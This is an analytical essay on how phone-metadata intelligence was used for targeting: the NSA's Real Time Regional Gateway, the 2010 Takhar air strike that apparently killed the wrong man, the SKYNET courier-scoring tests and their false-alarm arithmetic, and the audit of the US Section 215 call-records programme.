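In 2009, in remarks published by CENTCOM, the US command for the Middle East, Petraeus also attributed the fall in attacks to the extra American troops. The two statements are compatible, since several factors can contribute at once, but a general's thanks to a supporting agency are poor evidence of how much each one contributed.

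Independent researchers have concentrated on other causes. One is the "surge", which sent about 30,000 more US troops and moved many of them into small posts among the population. Another is the Sunni Awakening, in which tribes and former insurgents turned against al-Qaeda, often for American pay. A third is that Shia militias had already driven Sunnis out of much of Baghdad, leaving fewer people to attack. John Agnew and colleagues at the University of California, Los Angeles, argued for this last explanation in 2008, using satellite images that showed the lights of Sunni districts had dimmed before the surge could have had much effect.

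Stephen Biddle, Jeffrey Friedman and Jacob Shapiro compared these explanations in 2012, using declassified records of violence in each locality and 70 structured interviews with coalition participants. They found little support for the idea that violence fell because sectarian cleansing had run its course. They concluded that the decline required both the surge and the Awakening. Sunni groups had tried to break with al-Qaeda before 2007, but al-Qaeda crushed them when American troops were not there to protect them.

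None of this work measures the gateway's effect. The journalist Bob Woodward argued in 2008 that secret techniques for finding and killing insurgents mattered at least as much as the extra troops, but he relied on officials who had seen the classified results. A test like the 2012 study would compare the date each brigade began using the tools with the local trend in violence. This would be difficult because the tools, the troops and about 100 additional NSA geospatial analysts all arrived in 2007. The gateway plausibly made raids more effective, and successful raids plausibly made it safer for Sunnis to change sides, but nobody has shown how much the gateway contributed.

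Afghanistan gives some reason for caution, because the same tools did not produce the same fall in violence there, where there was no Awakening. Brian Goodman, the NSA's representative in Afghanistan until early 2009, said in the NSA's *What's Really Going on in Afghanistan?* (2009) that attacks had risen steadily since 2007. The gateway began operating there in mid-2008, so it did not cause the earlier part of the rise, and the coalition's commander thought his own troops' advances into Taliban areas had provoked more fighting.

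### The count for 2011

The NSA gave its most impressive figures for the gateway in a presentation for technical staff from the agency and its closest allies. It credited the gateway with a "key role" in 90% of all operations developed from signals intelligence in Afghanistan in 2011. By its count, this meant 2,270 capture or kill operations, 6,534 "enemies killed in action" and 1,117 detainees. Petraeus, who commanded in Afghanistan until that July, called the gateway the most significant signals intelligence support for soldiers in a decade.

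According to The Intercept's documents, the gateway was involved in more than 70% of all combat operations that year, though a caption in the same article puts the share at 80%. Goodman had said in 2009 that over 80% of combat operations used signals intelligence, which covers all interception, not just the gateway. If signals intelligence contributed to 80% of operations and the gateway to 90% of those, the gateway's share of the total would be 72%. That may explain the "more than 70%" figure, but the documents do not confirm it.

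The presentation does not define a "key role", which might mean finding a man's house or checking a number that others had supplied. It also does not explain who counted as an enemy or whether any operations killed or captured the wrong people. A disputed phone identification had led to an air strike in Takhar province the year before.

The proportions are also odd. If the three totals describe the same operations, troops killed almost three people per operation and nearly six for every person they detained. According to PBS's *Mapping Kill/Capture Missions in Afghanistan*, outside researchers who tallied kill and capture missions over 22 months found that the number of detainees grew faster than the number of dead. The NSA's death total may therefore include air strikes and ordinary battles in which the gateway supplied some information, although a reader of the slide would naturally attribute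 the deaths to the 2,270 operations.

The label "killed in action" also needs caution, because the military commonly applied it to unidentified dead unless evidence showed otherwise. The Intercept's *Manhunting in the Hindu Kush* describes US military slides on Operation Haymaker, a campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan from January 2012 to February 2013. Air strikes there killed at most 35 of their intended targets, while the military recorded more than 200 people as enemies killed in action. Some of the others were probably fighters travelling with the targets. These figures cannot be applied to the 2011 total of 6,534, but they are a reason not to read it as a count of confirmed insurgents. The Phoenix records of the dead had the same weakness.

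Ledgett told Fox News that the gateway reduced civilian deaths because it drew on multiple sources. But Kristian Berg Harpviken of the Peace Research Institute Oslo told Norway's broadcaster that the speed of the raids left less time to check the intelligence and that their number increased civilian harm. Neither man gave figures.

### Allied phone records

In Iraq the gateway held mainly American intercepts. In Afghanistan the NSA also wanted its allies' data, because Dutch, German, Danish and Norwegian troops were in areas where its own coverage was thin. The NSA helped these allies buy and use portable receivers that imitate a phone mast and collect the details of phones that connect to them. The receivers were nicknamed "dirtboxes" after their maker, Digital Receiver Technology. The Norwegians began collecting at two sites outside Kabul in February 2008.

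The NSA rewarded contributors according to how much they shared. The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had full access. Denmark, France, the Netherlands and Norway made up the rest of the "Nine Eyes". Members had to supply call metadata in real time or close to it, and in return they could use the gateway's data and receive immediate warnings of threats. Belgium, Germany, Italy, Spain and Sweden got some of the same help, with delays and limits. All five later joined the inner group, and Electrospaces (2019) traces that group until at least the end of 2014.

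The trade was valuable to small contingents. In late 2005, soon after the NSA and Norwegian intelligence first connected terminals at Bagram, the Norwegians asked the Americans whether someone was following their marines and learned that someone was. Insurgents ambushed the marines later that day, but the warning helped aircraft bomb the attackers, and no Norwegian was hurt.

It also took the data out of its owners' control. Norway's defence minister told the broadcaster that his country had no say in how other nations used its intelligence and did not review the use afterwards, though it required them to obey international law. A Norwegian officer could therefore approve the collection of phone records without learning whether soldiers had used them to find a house. Once software has combined several countries' records into one pattern of life, it may be impossible to tell which country's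 records mattered.

Denmark, France, Italy, Norway, Spain and Sweden shared about 259 million dirtbox records in the 30 days to 8 January 2013, or 8.6 million a day. Journalists who saw the NSA's charts later that year thought they showed the agency spying on Europeans. The Norwegian newspaper *Dagbladet* reported that the NSA had monitored 33 million Norwegian calls. The head of Norwegian intelligence replied that his own service had collected the records abroad and passed them on. The Intercept, two of whose founders had worked on the mistaken stories, re-examined the charts in 2019 and found that he was right.

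### The Mexican border

US officials discussed using the gateway against drug traffickers in February 2008, before it was running in Afghanistan. The Drug Enforcement Administration asked for up to $10 million to put one in its intelligence centre in El Paso, Texas. The Intercept reported that, according to the NSA's memo on the meeting, any such system would have to respect the role of the drug agency's Special Operations Division. That division taught agents to find a second, public route to evidence to conceal where a lead had come from. A defendant in such a case would not know that a phone had been matched to a person, so he could not challenge a mistaken match.

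Analysts used methods from the war zones against Mexican cartels before the Real Time Regional Gateway was used there. In the NSA's *From the Sandbox to Mexico* (2009), a Marine analyst described how two colleagues with war-zone experience tracked cartel members who used push-to-talk phones. They had far less data than in Iraq, and at first the collection system linked phones to the wrong cells, which would have made people appear to be in places they had never been. The analysts found the fault and worked with developers on a better database. They also discovered that traffickers bought phones in batches with consecutive numbers, so one known phone could lead to several others.

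By June 2010 the NSA's Texas centre was running its own gateway, mainly against drug cartels, though staff also used it to locate people smugglers. By August, pattern-of-life analysis had helped capture two of three wanted members of a cartel's "hit squad". Only 13 of the 28 staff in the branch responsible had received formal training.

In 2012 the centre began receiving bulk internet metadata from cables inside and outside the United States. This feed made up 85% of the data the gateway in Texas took in and contained 60% of the hits on its targets. The other 15% of the data contained the remaining 40% of the hits, nearly four times as many per record.

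## The Takhar air strike of 2010: a disputed identification by phone

On 2 September 2010, US special operations forces called in an air strike on a convoy of six cars in Takhar province, northern Afghanistan. Jets bombed one car, and helicopters then fired on the survivors. Ten men died. The NATO-led coalition announced that it had hit the Taliban's deputy "shadow governor" of Takhar, an official in the insurgents' parallel government. It described him as a senior member of an allied group, the Islamic Movement of Uzbekistan. Local people said the dead men had been campaigning in that month's parliamentary election.

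Kate Clark investigated the strike for eight months for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, a research group in Kabul, and published her findings in *The Takhar attack* (2011). She concluded that the coalition had mistaken the man it killed, Zabet Amanullah, for its target, Muhammad Amin. Amanullah was a former Taliban commander who had laid down his arms in 2001. Officers from the unit responsible agreed to talk to her, so the case offers a rare view of how the analysts reasoned.

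### From a prisoner to a convoy

Emptywheel's *Killing Democracy with Bad Intelligence* (2011) quotes the passages in which Clark relays the officers' account. Put together with the coalition's statements, they give this sequence:

1. A prisoner in US custody gave information that led the unit to his relative Muhammad Amin, the deputy shadow governor.
2. Analysts monitored mobile phones and mapped a cluster of Taliban and Uzbek militants around Amin.
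3. Amin had been calling numbers in Kabul. The analysts came to believe that the SIM card for one of these numbers had passed to Amin himself.
4. The man using that phone called himself Zabet Amanullah. The analysts took this for an alias.
5. The unit tracked the phone and watched its holder for days, then called in the strike on his car.

The first two steps were sound. Amin existed, he held the post, and the coalition had put him on its list of people to capture or kill, which had 744 names that month. He also knew Amanullah and spoke to him by phone. The analysts went wrong when they treated a number that Amin called as one that he used.

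It is still unknown why the analysts thought the SIM had changed hands. In the PBS documentary *Kill/Capture* (Grey and Edge, 2011), Clark said she could not tell whether the confusion had begun with the names or the phone numbers. Clark (2014) was more definite in *The Takhar Case*, writing that the unit had attributed Amanullah's SIM to the Taliban commander. But the intercepts remain secret, and the account of the order of events relies mainly on what the officers chose to tell her.

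The Real Time Regional Gateway was running in Afghanistan by then, though the published accounts do not show which software the analysts used. Software was good at the kind of contact mapping done on Amin, but the conclusion that he had acquired somebody else's SIM seems to have been a human judgement.

### What the name could have told them

Amanullah's life was easy to look up. Daily Kos' *A Targeted Killing* summarises the biography in Clark's report. He fought the Soviet occupation, became a lieutenant of Qazi Kabir, the most important strongman in Takhar, and then fell out with him. A rival faction imprisoned and tortured him for three years before he escaped and joined the Taliban. After the American invasion he handed in his weapons and moved to Pakistan, where he documented war crimes for a human rights group until Pakistani intelligence arrested and tortured him.

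By 2010 he was living openly in Kabul. The Independent's *Intelligence failures 'led to deaths of Afghan civilians'* reports that he studied English and computing there and had a stake in a pharmacy. That summer he returned to Takhar as election agent for his nephew, Abdul Wahid Khorasani, and local media covered the campaign.

The analysts knew none of this because they had no reason to look up a name they believed was false. When Clark pressed the officers about the real Amanullah, they replied that they had not been tracking a name but "targeting the telephones". They also knew little about Takhar, and told her they had never heard of Qazi Kabir, its governor from 2003 to 2005. General Petraeus, by then the coalition's commander, acknowledged that American forces had never understood local circumstances in Afghanistan as well as they eventually did in Iraq.

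The unit did not ask the Afghan authorities either. The provincial governor complained that the Americans had acted without informing them, according to extracts from Clark's report in the Dutch-language *Reconstructie aanval in Takhar met burgerdoden van 2 September 2010* (2011). Secrecy was a reasonable concern, since an official might have warned the target, but the unit could have watched election coverage on television without alerting anyone, and Clark thought that would have been enough.

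Bayes' rule, the odds formula from the courier example, shows how much the name should have changed the analysts' confidence. Suppose, using invented numbers, that they were 80% sure the SIM had passed to Amin, which is odds of 4 to 1. Then they hear the user call himself Zabet Amanullah. Anyone else who still had the SIM would naturally give a name other than Amin's. Amin would do so only when using an alias, say half the time. Hearing the name therefore halves the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%.

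One way to test the theory that Amin had the SIM was to check whether there was a real Zabet Amanullah from Takhar. If the SIM was still with its owner, there must be one. If Amin had it, there might still be one, either by coincidence or because Amin had borrowed the previous owner's name. If the chance of that is one in ten, finding a real Zabet Amanullah lowers the odds that Amin had the SIM to 0.2 to 1, a probability of about 17%. This enquiry would have made the theory unlikely rather than likely, but nobody made it.

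Amin later said that Amanullah had spoken to him by phone about two days before the strike and explained that he was supporting Khorasani to keep Qazi Kabir out of parliament. If the Americans recorded that call, they had evidence that Amin and Amanullah were different men, and they could have compared the two voices. They have not published any such comparison.

### What the coalition stood by

In its first statement, *Air Strike Targets Senior Insurgent Leader* (Office of the Secretary of Defense Public Affairs, 2010), the coalition said that several passengers carried weapons and that it had planned carefully to ensure no civilians were present. It reported eight to 12 insurgents killed or injured, although no ground force had been able to inspect the site.

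Ten days later, a team from the coalition and two Afghan ministries finished a review. ISAF Joint Command's *Assessment of civilian casualties in Takhar complete* (2010) reports that the team could not rule out civilian casualties but was very confident that the target had died. The Italian general in charge called the strike "selective, surgical and legitimate". He said the remaining question was why an election official or candidate had been travelling with a known terrorist. One obvious answer was that the man had been misidentified, but the team had taken his identity as settled.

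The reviewers also reported seeing no campaign material on the outside of the car in the aircraft's video. Grey and Edge's crew later found scraps of election posters at the site. Their film reports that police had escorted the election workers for part of the journey for fear of a Taliban attack, a danger that might well lead men on such a trip to carry guns.

Petraeus gave the firmest defence of the strike in *Kill/Capture*. "We didn't think," he told the reporters, "we knew." He cited days of continuous surveillance ("the unblinking eye") and other intelligence about what the man had been doing in Kabul and Takhar. US officials told the reporters that Amanullah led a double life and that his real name was Muhammad Amin. One official added that the man had been ordering attacks, and that insurgents had said afterwards that the Americans killed their target.

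Parts of this had some basis. Amanullah had been a Taliban commander and was in touch with a serving one. According to Columbia Journalism Review, the district chief told reporters soon after the strike that the candidate's party included a former jihadist commander named Amanullah, who had recently returned from a long trip to Pakistan. The coalition had said that its target came to Takhar from Pakistan that spring.

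Amin turned out to be alive, contrary to the coalition's account. Michael Semple, a former UN official and an expert on the Taliban, spent about six months finding him and met him in March 2011. Daily Kos quotes Semple as writing that the man had served as deputy governor, carried an identity card and described family relationships that matched the special forces' notes. In its reply to the coalition, quoted in *Pretty Unreal* (Foust, 2011), the network adds that Clark checked the officers' information about Amin against his account and two independent sources.

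Semple had worked with Amanullah and Clark had met him in 2008, so both investigators had reason to think well of him. But their regard for him doesn't explain how a living man could match the unit's notes on someone it had killed.

The Independent also reports evidence against a narrower claim the coalition could have made, that Amanullah was an insurgent in his own right. According to stamps in his passport, he was in India for medical treatment while the analysts believed their man was running operations in the north. The insurgents' remarks after the strike are weak evidence, because the coalition had announced the death of Takhar's deputy shadow governor that same day and they may have been repeating the news. Intelligence that is still secret might change this conclusion, but any new explanation would have to account for the evidence about Amin.

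No court has tested the identification. Habib Rahman, a bank worker, lost two brothers, two uncles and his father-in-law, Amanullah, in the strike. He asked the High Court in London to review the alleged role of the Serious Organised Crime Agency, a British police body, in compiling the target list. His lawyers acknowledged that they did not know whether British information had contributed to this strike. The agency denied any role in the list, and in November 2013 a judge dismissed the claim for lack of evidence. Reprieve, a human rights group, accused the agency in 2016 of dissembling to the judge. Clark wrote in 2014 that the US military had never accepted that it killed the wrong man.

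### A precise location and an uncertain name

Takhar is an extreme example of a general weakness in phone tracking. As in Iraq, finding a phone does not identify the person carrying it. *Killing the SIMs* (Gregory, 2014) describes a drone-mounted device called Gilgamesh that imitates a phone mast and can locate a SIM card to within 30 feet (about nine metres). But Gregory also quotes a former drone operator for the special operations command that ordered the Takhar strike, who told The Intercept that after a strike "we don't know who's behind it, who's holding it".

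The coalition's general called the information behind the strike "extremely accurate", and he was right about the phone's location, but locating a phone does not establish who is carrying it. Continuous video surveillance adds less than it seems to, because a camera that follows a phone's holder for a week can show that the same man carried it all week but not what his name is. Like the drone over the garage in the courier example, the camera was pointed there because of the phone lead.

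Once the phone was attributed to Amin, ordinary behaviour seemed to fit him. A call to a Taliban official looked like one insurgent reporting to another, a journey to Takhar looked like a deputy governor returning to his province, and the men in the cars looked like his bodyguard. Each observation was equally consistent with an election agent who had kept up with old comrades, so none of them should have raised anyone's confidence that the user was Amin. But an analyst who already believed the attribution would have seen each one as further confirmation.

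Initial identifications that don't rely on phones can also mislead. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed an Afghan, Zemari Ahmadi, and members of his family. The Intercept (2021) reports that the official inquiry blamed "confirmation bias and communications breakdowns" during eight hours of aerial surveillance. Ahmadi had picked up a laptop bag and driven a Toyota Corolla, a very common car in Afghanistan. An outdated record can also mislabel a building, as happened before the Minab school strike of 2026.

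### Counting the people near the phone

Nine of the ten men killed in Takhar were not on any target list. The unit assumed they were fighters because of who they were travelling with. Clark asked US military lawyers to clarify whether being near a listed man is enough for someone presumed to be a civilian to be treated as a presumed combatant.

Leaked slides on Operation Haymaker, the later campaign in north-eastern Afghanistan, show how often strikes killed people other than the target. A table covering five months of 2012 allows a comparison of air strikes with raids:

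| | Air strikes | Ground raids |
|---|---|---|
| Missions | 27 | 27 |
| Intended targets killed or captured | 19 | 13 |
| Total killed | 155 | 2 |
| Total captured | – | 61 |
| "Success rate" on the slide | 70% | 48% |

The Intercept notes that the table is unclear about whether the 155 dead include the 19 targets. If they do, 136 of the 155 dead, or 88%, were not the intended targets. If they don't, the figure is 155 of 174, or 89%.

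The success rate on the slide is targets divided by missions, so 19 hits in 27 strikes gives 70% however many other people died. By that measure, air strikes were more successful than raids. Of the 61 people captured in raids, 48 were not the targets, but soldiers could question them and let them go. A raid on Amanullah's convoy would have let soldiers check his passport and question many witnesses.

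Some of the other dead were probably fighters, but the military's labels don't establish how many. The anonymous intelligence source who leaked the slides, a critic of the strikes, said that unidentified men of military age were counted as enemies by default. His account is unofficial, but it fits the first statement on the Takhar strike, which described everyone hit as an insurgent before anybody had visited the site.

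The US military told Grey and Edge that fewer than 1% of its kill or capture operations harmed civilians. If unidentified men count as enemies until someone proves otherwise, and the only people who could prove it live in a remote valley, that percentage will be low even if the intelligence is poor.

Visual checks did not always settle who a target was either. In October 2012 officers requested a strike on Qari Munib, a Taliban subcommander. The conditions included a match with signals intelligence and a visual identification within 24 hours of the strike, and the form recorded confidence of between nine and ten out of ten. Days later a drone filmed a man in a white cap at a compound where Munib was known to sleep. Analysts "correlated" the image with signals linked to Munib, and the drone fired. The military's summary recorded one enemy killed, with confirmation that it was Munib still pending.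 Five days after the strike, NATO announced that Afghan and coalition forces had killed Munib the day before, which, if that date is right, means the man in the white cap was someone else.

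## SKYNET and the call-records programme: testing what phone records can reveal

In 2012 researchers at the NSA were testing SKYNET, a program named after the computer network in the *Terminator* films. It compared tens of millions of Pakistani phones with a few that al-Qaeda's couriers had used, and ranked them by how similar they were. The analysts behind the Takhar strike had started with a named man and attached the wrong phone to him, whereas SKYNET did not start with a particular person.

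Al-Qaeda's leaders sent messages by courier because phones could give them away, and a courier had led the CIA to bin Laden the year before. But a courier who carries a phone leaves a record of his route with the phone company. The documents Edward Snowden leaked include the researchers' slides about their tests. The slides give error rates, unlike most of the newsletter articles about the gateway.

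### Learning from seven phones

The NSA's *SKYNET*, dated 5 June 2012, examines whether "a handful of courier selectors" could lead to other phones used in similar ways. The researchers deliberately left out contact chaining and scanned every selector seen in Pakistan that had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan, about 55 million in all, so they could in principle find a courier who had never called a known suspect.

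The call records came from Pakistan's major phone companies. Software first turned each phone's metadata into 80 numbers, or features, describing its pattern of life, social network and travel. One was the number of different cell towers the phone had used, which was higher for couriers than for typical Pakistanis. The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), a second set of NSA slides, lists other signs the program looked for, such as swapping SIMs or handsets, often switching the phone off, only receiving calls, and making overnight trips. Many innocent people show the same signs. A lorry driver makes overnight trips, and someone short of credit may only receive calls.

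The researchers had seven couriers' phones, each identified by its number and SIM. Their first method averaged the couriers' features and scored other phones by how close they came to that average. To test it, they set aside each courier's phone in turn, calculated the average from the other six, and compared its score with those of random Pakistani phones. This procedure, known as cross-validation, matters because a program can easily recognise a phone it has already learned from.

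With the threshold set to catch half the couriers, the averaging method flagged 20% of ordinary phones, which would be 11 million across Pakistan.

The researchers then tried a random forest, which combines many decision trees. Each tree is a chain of yes-or-no questions, such as whether a phone used more than 40 towers in a month and whether it received more calls than it made. The software chooses the questions that best separate couriers from other people in its training examples. A single tree tends to fit chance patterns in those examples, so the forest builds each tree from a random selection of examples and features. A phone's score is, in effect, the share of trees that classify its user as a courier. The forest can learn combinations, such as heavy travel by a phone that makes few calls, which an average obscures.

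To get more training examples, the researchers searched NSA intelligence reports for the word "courier", collected the mobile numbers in the matching reports and kept those with "interesting" travel patterns. The last row below shows the results with these phones added to the training data.

| Method | False-alarm rate at a 50% miss rate | Average ranking measure | Top 500 already under surveillance | Top 100 already under surveillance |
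|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 1/23,000 | 0.64 (expected) | 0.13 (expected) |
| Closeness to the average courier | 20% | 1/18,000 | – | – |
| Random forest, known couriers | 0.18% | 1/9.9 | 5 | 1 |
| Random forest, with phones from reports | 0.008% | 1/14 | 21 | 6 |

The false-alarm rates and ranking measures come from tests on 100,000 random phones, and the last two columns come from scoring all 55 million. Mean reciprocal rank, the ranking measure, is the average of 1 divided by each held-out courier's position in the list, so higher is better.

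The added phones cut the false-alarm rate by a factor of more than 20, but the average ranking got slightly worse. This can happen because the false-alarm figure depends on where the middle-ranked courier falls, while the ranking measure depends almost entirely on the highest-ranked ones. With seven couriers, a score of 1/14 would result if one came second and the other six ranked too low to count. The researchers' closing summary gave the measure as about 1/10, the result without the added phones.

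### Rare targets in a large population

A false-alarm rate of 0.008% sounds excellent, but the number of people it affects depends on how many the program scores:

0.18% × 55,000,000 = 99,000

0.008% × 55,000,000 = 4,400

If 100 of the 55 million phones belonged to couriers (an illustrative figure), a program with a 50% miss rate would flag 50 of them along with 4,400 other people. About 1 in 90 of the people flagged would be a courier. At the higher false-alarm rate, it would be about 1 in 2,000.

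Bayes' rule gives the same answer. The odds that a random phone is a courier's are 1 to 550,000. The likelihood ratio is 0.5 ÷ 0.00008 = 6,250, which raises the odds for a flagged phone to 1 to 88. In the earlier example of the district with 100,000 men, the likelihood ratio was only 50, but a flagged man had a 5% chance of being a courier. SKYNET's ratio was 125 times higher, but a flagged phone had only about a 1% chance of being a courier's, because couriers were so much rarer.

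The share of flagged people who are couriers depends heavily on the assumed number of couriers. It would be about 1 in 10 if there were 1,000 couriers and 1 in 880 if there were 10. For half the flagged phones to be couriers' in the original case, the program could raise only 50 false alarms among 55 million phones, or fewer than one in a million. A test on 100,000 phones is too small to measure such a low rate, as even the 0.008% figure represents just eight phones.

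These odds are still useful for choosing whom to look at next. A flagged phone is about 6,000 times as likely to be a courier's as one picked at random. At an hour per phone, one analyst could review all 4,450 flagged phones in a little over two years, a workload a large agency could manage. The 0.18% version would take about 50 years.

The researchers also looked at the top of the ranking instead of everyone above a threshold, which should make each person selected more likely to be a courier. But a high rank in a small test does not carry over to a whole country. A courier whose phone ranked second among 100,000 had one ordinary phone above his. If ordinary phones score that high at the same rate across Pakistan, about 550 would rank above his, and he would miss the top 500.

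### What the top of the list contained

The researchers did not know who Pakistan's other couriers were, so they counted how many high-scoring phones the NSA was already monitoring. They found 21 in the top 500, where a random draw would be expected to include 0.64, and took this as a sign that they were "on the right track".

The result does show that the program performed better than chance, but surveillance covers many people who are not couriers. If the researchers' baseline of 0.13 monitored phones per 100 applied to all 55 million, the NSA was monitoring roughly 70,000 phones in Pakistan. The part of the list that The Intercept (2015) published included supposed members of al-Qaeda and the Taliban, members of Pakistan's own intelligence service, and a "Sikh Extremist", who is unlikely to have been an al-Qaeda courier.

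The count may also be partly circular. The additional training phones came from the NSA's own reports, and the agency may already have been monitoring some of them. If the researchers left these in the ranking, the count would include phones the program had been trained on. The researchers also pointed to many unmonitored phones with "interesting travel patterns", but the program was bound to find some because it selected phones partly for their travel.

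### Ahmad Zaidan

The highest-scoring phone among those that had travelled to Peshawar and Lahore "probably" belonged to Ahmad Muaffaq Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad. He had interviewed bin Laden several times and received his recorded messages for broadcast. The slide showed his photograph and a terrorist watch-list number, and listed him as a member of al-Qaeda and the Muslim Brotherhood and as working for Al Jazeera.

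Zaidan "absolutely" denied belonging to either group, and later told The Intercept that monitoring journalists was "immoral and unethical". Peter Bergen, an American journalist who had interviewed bin Laden, said that by the standard apparently applied to Zaidan, any journalist who spent time with al-Qaeda would be suspect. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ troubled by report US spied on Al-Jazeera journalist in Pakistan* (2015) objected to treating legitimate newsgathering as evidence of terrorism.

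SKYNET probably did not produce the al-Qaeda label. Zaidan's watch-list number suggests that the government already had a file on him. The NSA declined to explain either the label or how it used SKYNET. Letters from bin Laden's house are some evidence against the label. In August 2010 bin Laden told his deputies to encourage Zaidan's plans for a documentary, but to make any suggestions indirectly and not interfere in how he ran it. This seems more like a way to treat a friendly reporter than a member of his own organisation.

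In a sense the program worked as designed. A reporter who meets militants may make the same journeys as the men who carry their messages. More training data would help little if journalists and couriers leave similar records. Someone may then mistake the score for confirmation of the file, when both may reflect the same interviews.

### Was the test a fair one?

Patrick Ball, a statistician who directs research at the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, was the best-known critic of the test. Nextgov's *Did NSA’s Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* quotes him as saying that there are very few known terrorists to train and test such a model on, and that the assessment would be worthless if the NSA had used the same records for both. He was more measured in SC Magazine's *Is an NSA algorithm really killing thousands of innocent people?*, calling the random forest a good algorithm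 but the training data insufficient and unrepresentative, and the validation inadequate.

His harshest charge does not apply to the couriers, because the researchers left each one out of the training data before testing on it, but it may apply to the ordinary phones. The forest was trained on 100,000 random Pakistani phones, and the researchers reported results on 100,000 test phones without explaining whether they were the same ones. If they were, the forest had already been trained on those phones as innocent examples, and the reported false-alarm rate would be too low.

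The small number of couriers is a more serious weakness. A 50% miss rate among seven phones means that the program caught three or four. A program that could catch only a quarter of all couriers would still catch at least three out of seven about one time in four. The seven phones may also not be independent examples. If two belonged to one man, or to two men who travelled together, then holding one out still left a near-copy in the training data. And all seven belonged to couriers whom American intelligence had identified, so more careful ones might behave differently.

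Some of the test was sound, including the researchers' assumption that none of the random phones belonged to a courier. If there were 100 couriers in Pakistan, a sample of 100,000 phones would have only about a one in six chance of including any.

The results also depended on which innocent phones the researchers compared with the couriers' phones. The averaging method's early error rates were between 10 and 20%, but it did much worse when the comparison included only phones that had stayed in Pakistan and Afghanistan. A random sample of those phones would still include few reporters, bus drivers or cloth merchants who regularly travel between Peshawar and Lahore, the people the program would be most likely to confuse with couriers.

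### Leads for analysts

In 2016 Christian Grothoff and J.M. Porup of Ars Technica, a technology news site, linked the program to drone strikes. Privacy International's *NSA SKYNET may have killed thousands of innocent people* summarises their argument that American strikes had killed between 2,500 and 4,000 people since 2004, that the government had classified most of them as extremists, and that flaws in the NSA's method meant they might have been innocent.

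There is a serious possibility that many of the dead were innocent, but the link to SKYNET is speculation. No published document shows a strike made on a SKYNET score alone. The death toll also starts in 2004, and the researchers still called their findings preliminary in June 2012, so the scores can't explain deaths in the campaign's early years.

The usual reply to the critics is that the scores were only leads. Jim Treinen, a security researcher, told SC Magazine that the algorithm was more likely to be advisory, with people making the final decisions. The second set of slides that The Intercept published supports this. Analysts looked for a phone's regular meeting places, identified the other phones present at those towers at the same time, and checked them for shared contacts and handsets. They used Sidekicks, the tool from the gateway, to see who was travelling with whom. In the last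 step, a "human in the loop" would "evaluate, add value, prioritize".

The software searched call records and scored phones, while analysts did much of the linking and decided which phones to examine further. The published record on Pakistan shows only that a high score could lead to closer surveillance, whereas software later used in Gaza scored people as possible targets for attack.

But most of the analysts' checks used the same phone records as the score, so agreement between the two was weak confirmation, as in the courier example. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, said in 2014 that "we kill people based on metadata". His remark is a reason not to assume that a lead from phone records would always be checked against other sources, though it does not show that SKYNET had a part in any strike.

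### Contact chaining in the United States

In the same years the NSA ran a very different search on Americans' phone records. Phone companies gave the agency nearly all their customers' call metadata every day, under a secret court's interpretation of Section 215 of the USA PATRIOT Act, the law that expanded surveillance powers after the attacks of September 2001. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency that reviews counterterrorism programmes, describes how the programme worked in its *Report on the Telephone Records Program* (2014). Its members had access to classified documents and briefings.

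The NSA told the board that it did not search these records for patterns. Each search had to begin with a seed, a phone number or other selector that one of 22 designated officials had approved. The official needed "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the seed was associated with a terrorist organisation. One intelligence report might show that someone had emailed a known suspect to further terrorist activity, and another might give a phone number that he was believed to use. Together the two would be enough. (If the second report had the wrong number, as in Takhar, the search would begin with a stranger.)

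The software then chained outwards from the seed and blocked any attempt to go beyond the third step. The board worked out how quickly the chain grows if every phone has 75 contacts and none of them overlap:

| Step | Calculation | Numbers reached |
|---|---|---|
| First | 75 | 75 |
| Second | 75 × 75 | 5,625 |
| Third | 75 × 75 × 75 | 421,875 |

Each step of chaining adds more contacts, but a smaller share of them are accomplices. Suppose a plotter's first 75 contacts include 3 accomplices, the next 5,625 include 10, and the last 421,875 include 20. An analyst checking phone numbers at random would find an accomplice about once in 25 tries at the first step, 560 at the second, and 21,000 at the third. Chaining does much better than SKYNET at first, because a suspect's contacts are far more likely to be suspects than random people are, but it loses most of that advantage by the third step.

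The NSA used fewer than 300 seeds in 2012. The board estimated that, at 421,875 numbers per seed, the results could cover more than 120 million phone numbers. The true figure was probably lower, because people who call each other tend to have contacts in common, and technicians could remove high-volume numbers.

From late 2012 the secret court also let the NSA automatically search its database from all the approved seeds and keep the results in a "corporate store". Analysts could search this store using numbers that no official had approved and apply "the full range" of the agency's methods to it. The rule about starting from a suspect therefore limited which records went into the store, but not what analysts could do with them. The court's rules would have allowed the NSA to score the stored records as SKYNET did, but this is not evidence that it did so.

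### The 2014 audit

The board concluded that the programme had "shown minimal value". It found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the records had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and it knew of no attack they had helped stop. In seven years they had arguably helped identify one unknown terrorism suspect, who was not planning an attack and whom the FBI might have found anyway.

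This evidence is better than any that exists for the NSA's other phone-records systems. The board sent its draft account of the programme's effectiveness to the intelligence agencies to check for errors and omissions, so they could have pointed out any success the board had missed. The finding does not show that the gateway failed in Afghanistan, where insurgents were more common and troops could raid a house within hours.

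The NSA argued that chaining let it trace a suspect's contacts quickly across several phone companies, and that people never saw the vast majority of the records. The records could also show that a foreign plot had no American connection, which kept investigators from wasting time. The board accepted that ruling out such a connection had some value in an emergency but doubted that it justified collecting the whole country's call records. It also thought the leads on known suspects largely duplicated what the FBI found for itself.

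Two of the five members disagreed with the recommendation to end the programme. One of them, Rachel Brand, argued that its value might become clear only during another large plot. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the programme as insurance, but it makes the programme hard to judge, because no number of years without such a plot would be evidence against it.

### The replacement and its cost

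In 2015 Congress ended the bulk collection. Under the new law the phone companies kept the records, and the NSA could ask for those within two steps of an approved target. *The History and Future of Mass Metadata Surveillance*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, reports that the NSA still collected records from more than 19 million phone numbers in 2018. There were 11 new targets that year, but some of the records may have come from orders covering 40 targets in 2017. Dividing by 40 gives an average of at least 484,313 numbers per target.

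That is more than the board's example reached in three steps. To reach 484,313 numbers in two, each phone would need almost 700 contacts. Few people have that many, but robocallers and businesses do, and POGO warns that robocalls probably inflated the total. If a target calls a pharmacy that 5,000 customers also call, the pharmacy adds almost as many numbers as his 74 other contacts would if they had 75 contacts each. Some measures of centrality would even make the pharmacy look like the most important member of the network.

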